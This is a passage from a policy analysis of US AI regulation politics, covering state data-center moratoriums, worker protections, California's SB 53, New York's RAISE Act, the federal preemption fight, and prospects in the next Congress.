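| Worker protections | Illinois's rules on AI in hiring and firing; union contracts | California's "No Robo Bosses" bill, which the governor vetoed; a federal bill to count jobs lost to AI |
| Frontier safety | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | The Sanders–Casar ban and other federal bills |

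In spring 2026, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on data centers. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it because it made no exception for a project that had local support in the town of Jay. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, opponents of data centers then turned to ballot measures. Three of the six-month moratoriums that voters approved in November were in Maine, and the town of Hollis will vote on another on December 8. Hollis officials have lowered the proposal's size threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, about the size of a large house.

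New York later adopted a statewide pause like the one Maine's governor had refused. By the spring, legislators in a dozen states had proposed moratoriums. In Ohio, campaigners want a statewide vote on banning data centers that need 25 megawatts or more. The November measures were all local, but 23 states let citizens put statewide questions like this one on the ballot. Even an unsuccessful petition might drive some projects away, since no large company wants to build where a vote could stop construction halfway.

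Workers have gained much less. The Illinois law, which took effect in January 2026, requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing, and forbids uses that discriminate. But the state passed it in 2024, long before the HELP report. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying entirely on software to discipline or fire people. Understanding AI reported that unions have slowed the arrival of driverless cars in some cities, including Boston. None of these measures would do much about the mass unemployment Sanders warns of, and Congress has adopted none of the HELP report's main remedies.

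The frontier safety laws address risks close to loss of control, but mostly by requiring companies to disclose what they are doing. SB 53, which Wiener wrote and Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

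The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to drop that ban and lower the fines before she agreed to sign. Neither state can therefore use these laws to stop a company from training a dangerous model, a power Sanders and Casar want the federal government to have.

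The dates also show that the left's campaign didn't produce these laws. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 a week before Sanders's staff published the HELP report. The backlash could still have helped the laws survive.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws. It is the best test of whether populists and frontier safety advocates have a common interest, because broad enough preemption would cancel the state laws both groups want.

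In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate but has to deal with taxes or spending, so Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with some exceptions, then abandoned it and moved to delete the ban, which the Senate did on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

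The opposition was weaker than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the ban, voted to delete it once he knew he had lost. A few Republicans had decided the outcome beforehand by joining the Democrats. Hawley opposed the ban, Bannon campaigned against it, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to remove it. These opponents talked mainly about protecting children, artists and states' rights, and much less about catastrophic risk.

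Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, through the annual defense bill, and failed. Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so he used it to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later anyway.

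The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and most rules about data-center infrastructure. The White House followed this approach in the framework it published in March 2026. The first part was about protecting children, and local governments would keep their zoning powers over data centers. But the framework would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI.

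These exceptions could split the opposition. Under such a law, residents of Howell Township could still refuse a data center and a state could still protect teenagers from chatbots, but California and New York would probably lose the power to enforce the central parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Frontier safety advocates would lose almost everything they have won in the states, and many of the people who filled county meetings in 2026 would have little reason to object to the law.

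Right-wing populists probably helped protect the two laws. The July 2025 ban would have blocked both, and Democrats couldn't have defeated it without Republican votes. Left-wing populists deserve less credit for the ban's defeat, because Democrats already opposed it and Sanders's campaign on AI had barely begun. By 2026 the backlash had given members of both parties another reason not to vote for something the industry wanted. That must have made preemption harder to pass, though it's impossible to say by how much.

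The alliance has held so far mostly because the early proposals threatened all its members at once. It hasn't faced a vote on a bill that leaves data-center limits and child safety laws in place but cancels frontier safety laws. Sanders would almost certainly oppose such a bill, since he wants far stricter controls on AI development. It's less clear how a Republican who had heard only about electricity costs would vote.

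### How Republicans have responded

Josh Hawley of Missouri comes closest to Sanders's position. Understanding AI reported that he told an Axios event the moratorium's sponsors were getting at "the real concern people have" and put the loss of paying jobs "at the top of the list" of AI's risks. He worked with Mark Warner on the bill to track job losses, although Warner had called the moratorium "idiocy".

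Hawley has also gone further on frontier safety than most progressives. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them before release to federal tests for dangers including loss of control. Hawley is a conservative who has taken up both economic anger and fear of uncontrollable AI, but one senator isn't much evidence about his party.

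Ron DeSantis has focused on states' power to regulate. When Republicans revived the push for federal preemption of state AI laws in late 2025, he called it a subsidy to Big Tech and complained that it would stop states from dealing with data centers' demands for electricity and water. He then proposed that Florida let local governments refuse data centers. His argument also protects state AI safety laws, but only as long as Republicans who share it want states to keep power over AI models as well as land.

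Bannon attacks the industry in language Sanders could use and is just as hostile to its billionaires. He matters mainly because he reaches Trump's supporters, who are unlikely to take advice from a democratic socialist. A senator can hear the same complaint from the left and the right without either man endorsing the other.

The White House has mostly taken the industry's side. In October 2025, David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulation that would hurt smaller companies. He then helped write the preemption order. His charge is worth taking seriously because established companies can often afford compliance better than new ones, but it doesn't fit SB 53 very well, since the law's main duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

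Republican-leaning campaigners have also tried to use Sanders to argue against regulation. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad that promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit", according to White. The Republican it supported, Senator Roger Marshall, lost. The group spent only $81,000, so his loss doesn't show whether the message works, but this is the kind of ad safety advocates feared if their cause became left-wing.

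### What the next Congress could do

*Sanders: 'Medicare for All' will be HELP priority* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Democrats will have a House majority and 56 of 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sanders expects to chair the HELP Committee, where the senior Republican will probably be Rand Paul of Kentucky, a libertarian who usually opposes economic regulation.

Sanders told reporters that his priority would be Medicare for All, his plan for government health insurance, so AI will have to share the committee's time. He said he would move the plan "as aggressively as we can", but also promised a "hard look" at what AI and robotics are doing to Americans' well-being, according to News From The States' *US Sen. Bernie Sanders vows to revive 'Medicare for All' debate* (2026).

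As chair in 2023, he got Howard Schultz of Starbucks to testify about the company's treatment of unions by scheduling a vote on a subpoena. He did the same with drug-company executives the following year. He could use this method to question AI executives about the jobs they expect to eliminate, or about the warnings of catastrophe he often quotes. Other Democrats have similar plans. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

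The HELP Committee handles labor law, so Sanders could hold hearings there on the 32-hour week, union rights, or the Warner–Hawley plan to count jobs lost to AI. But the data-center moratorium and the superintelligence ban belong to the Commerce Committee, and Gioino noted that the ban hadn't moved there since September. All of these bills will expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

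A bill would usually need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take eleven Republicans if every senator voted. Sanders hopes to avoid the filibuster on Medicare for All by using a budget bill. The same approach might work for a tax on AI companies, but a ban on superintelligence has too little to do with the budget to qualify.

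The bills with the best chance of passing are therefore ones that Republicans have already helped write. Hawley's testing bill is the strongest of these on frontier safety, but the much milder Gottheimer–Lawler guidelines would be easier to pass. Casar's "skinny bill" might also attract some Republicans. The moratorium is less likely to pass because several Democrats have already rejected it.

The election may matter sooner in the states. Bonatesta reported that Democrats will control at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers, which they have not done since before the 2010 elections. They could pass more data-center pauses or copy SB 53. Either would give the industry a stronger reason to ask Congress for a single national law. Democrats in Congress would then have to decide which state powers to give up in return for federal rules, and frontier safety advocates would want those rules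 to do more than SB 53 does.
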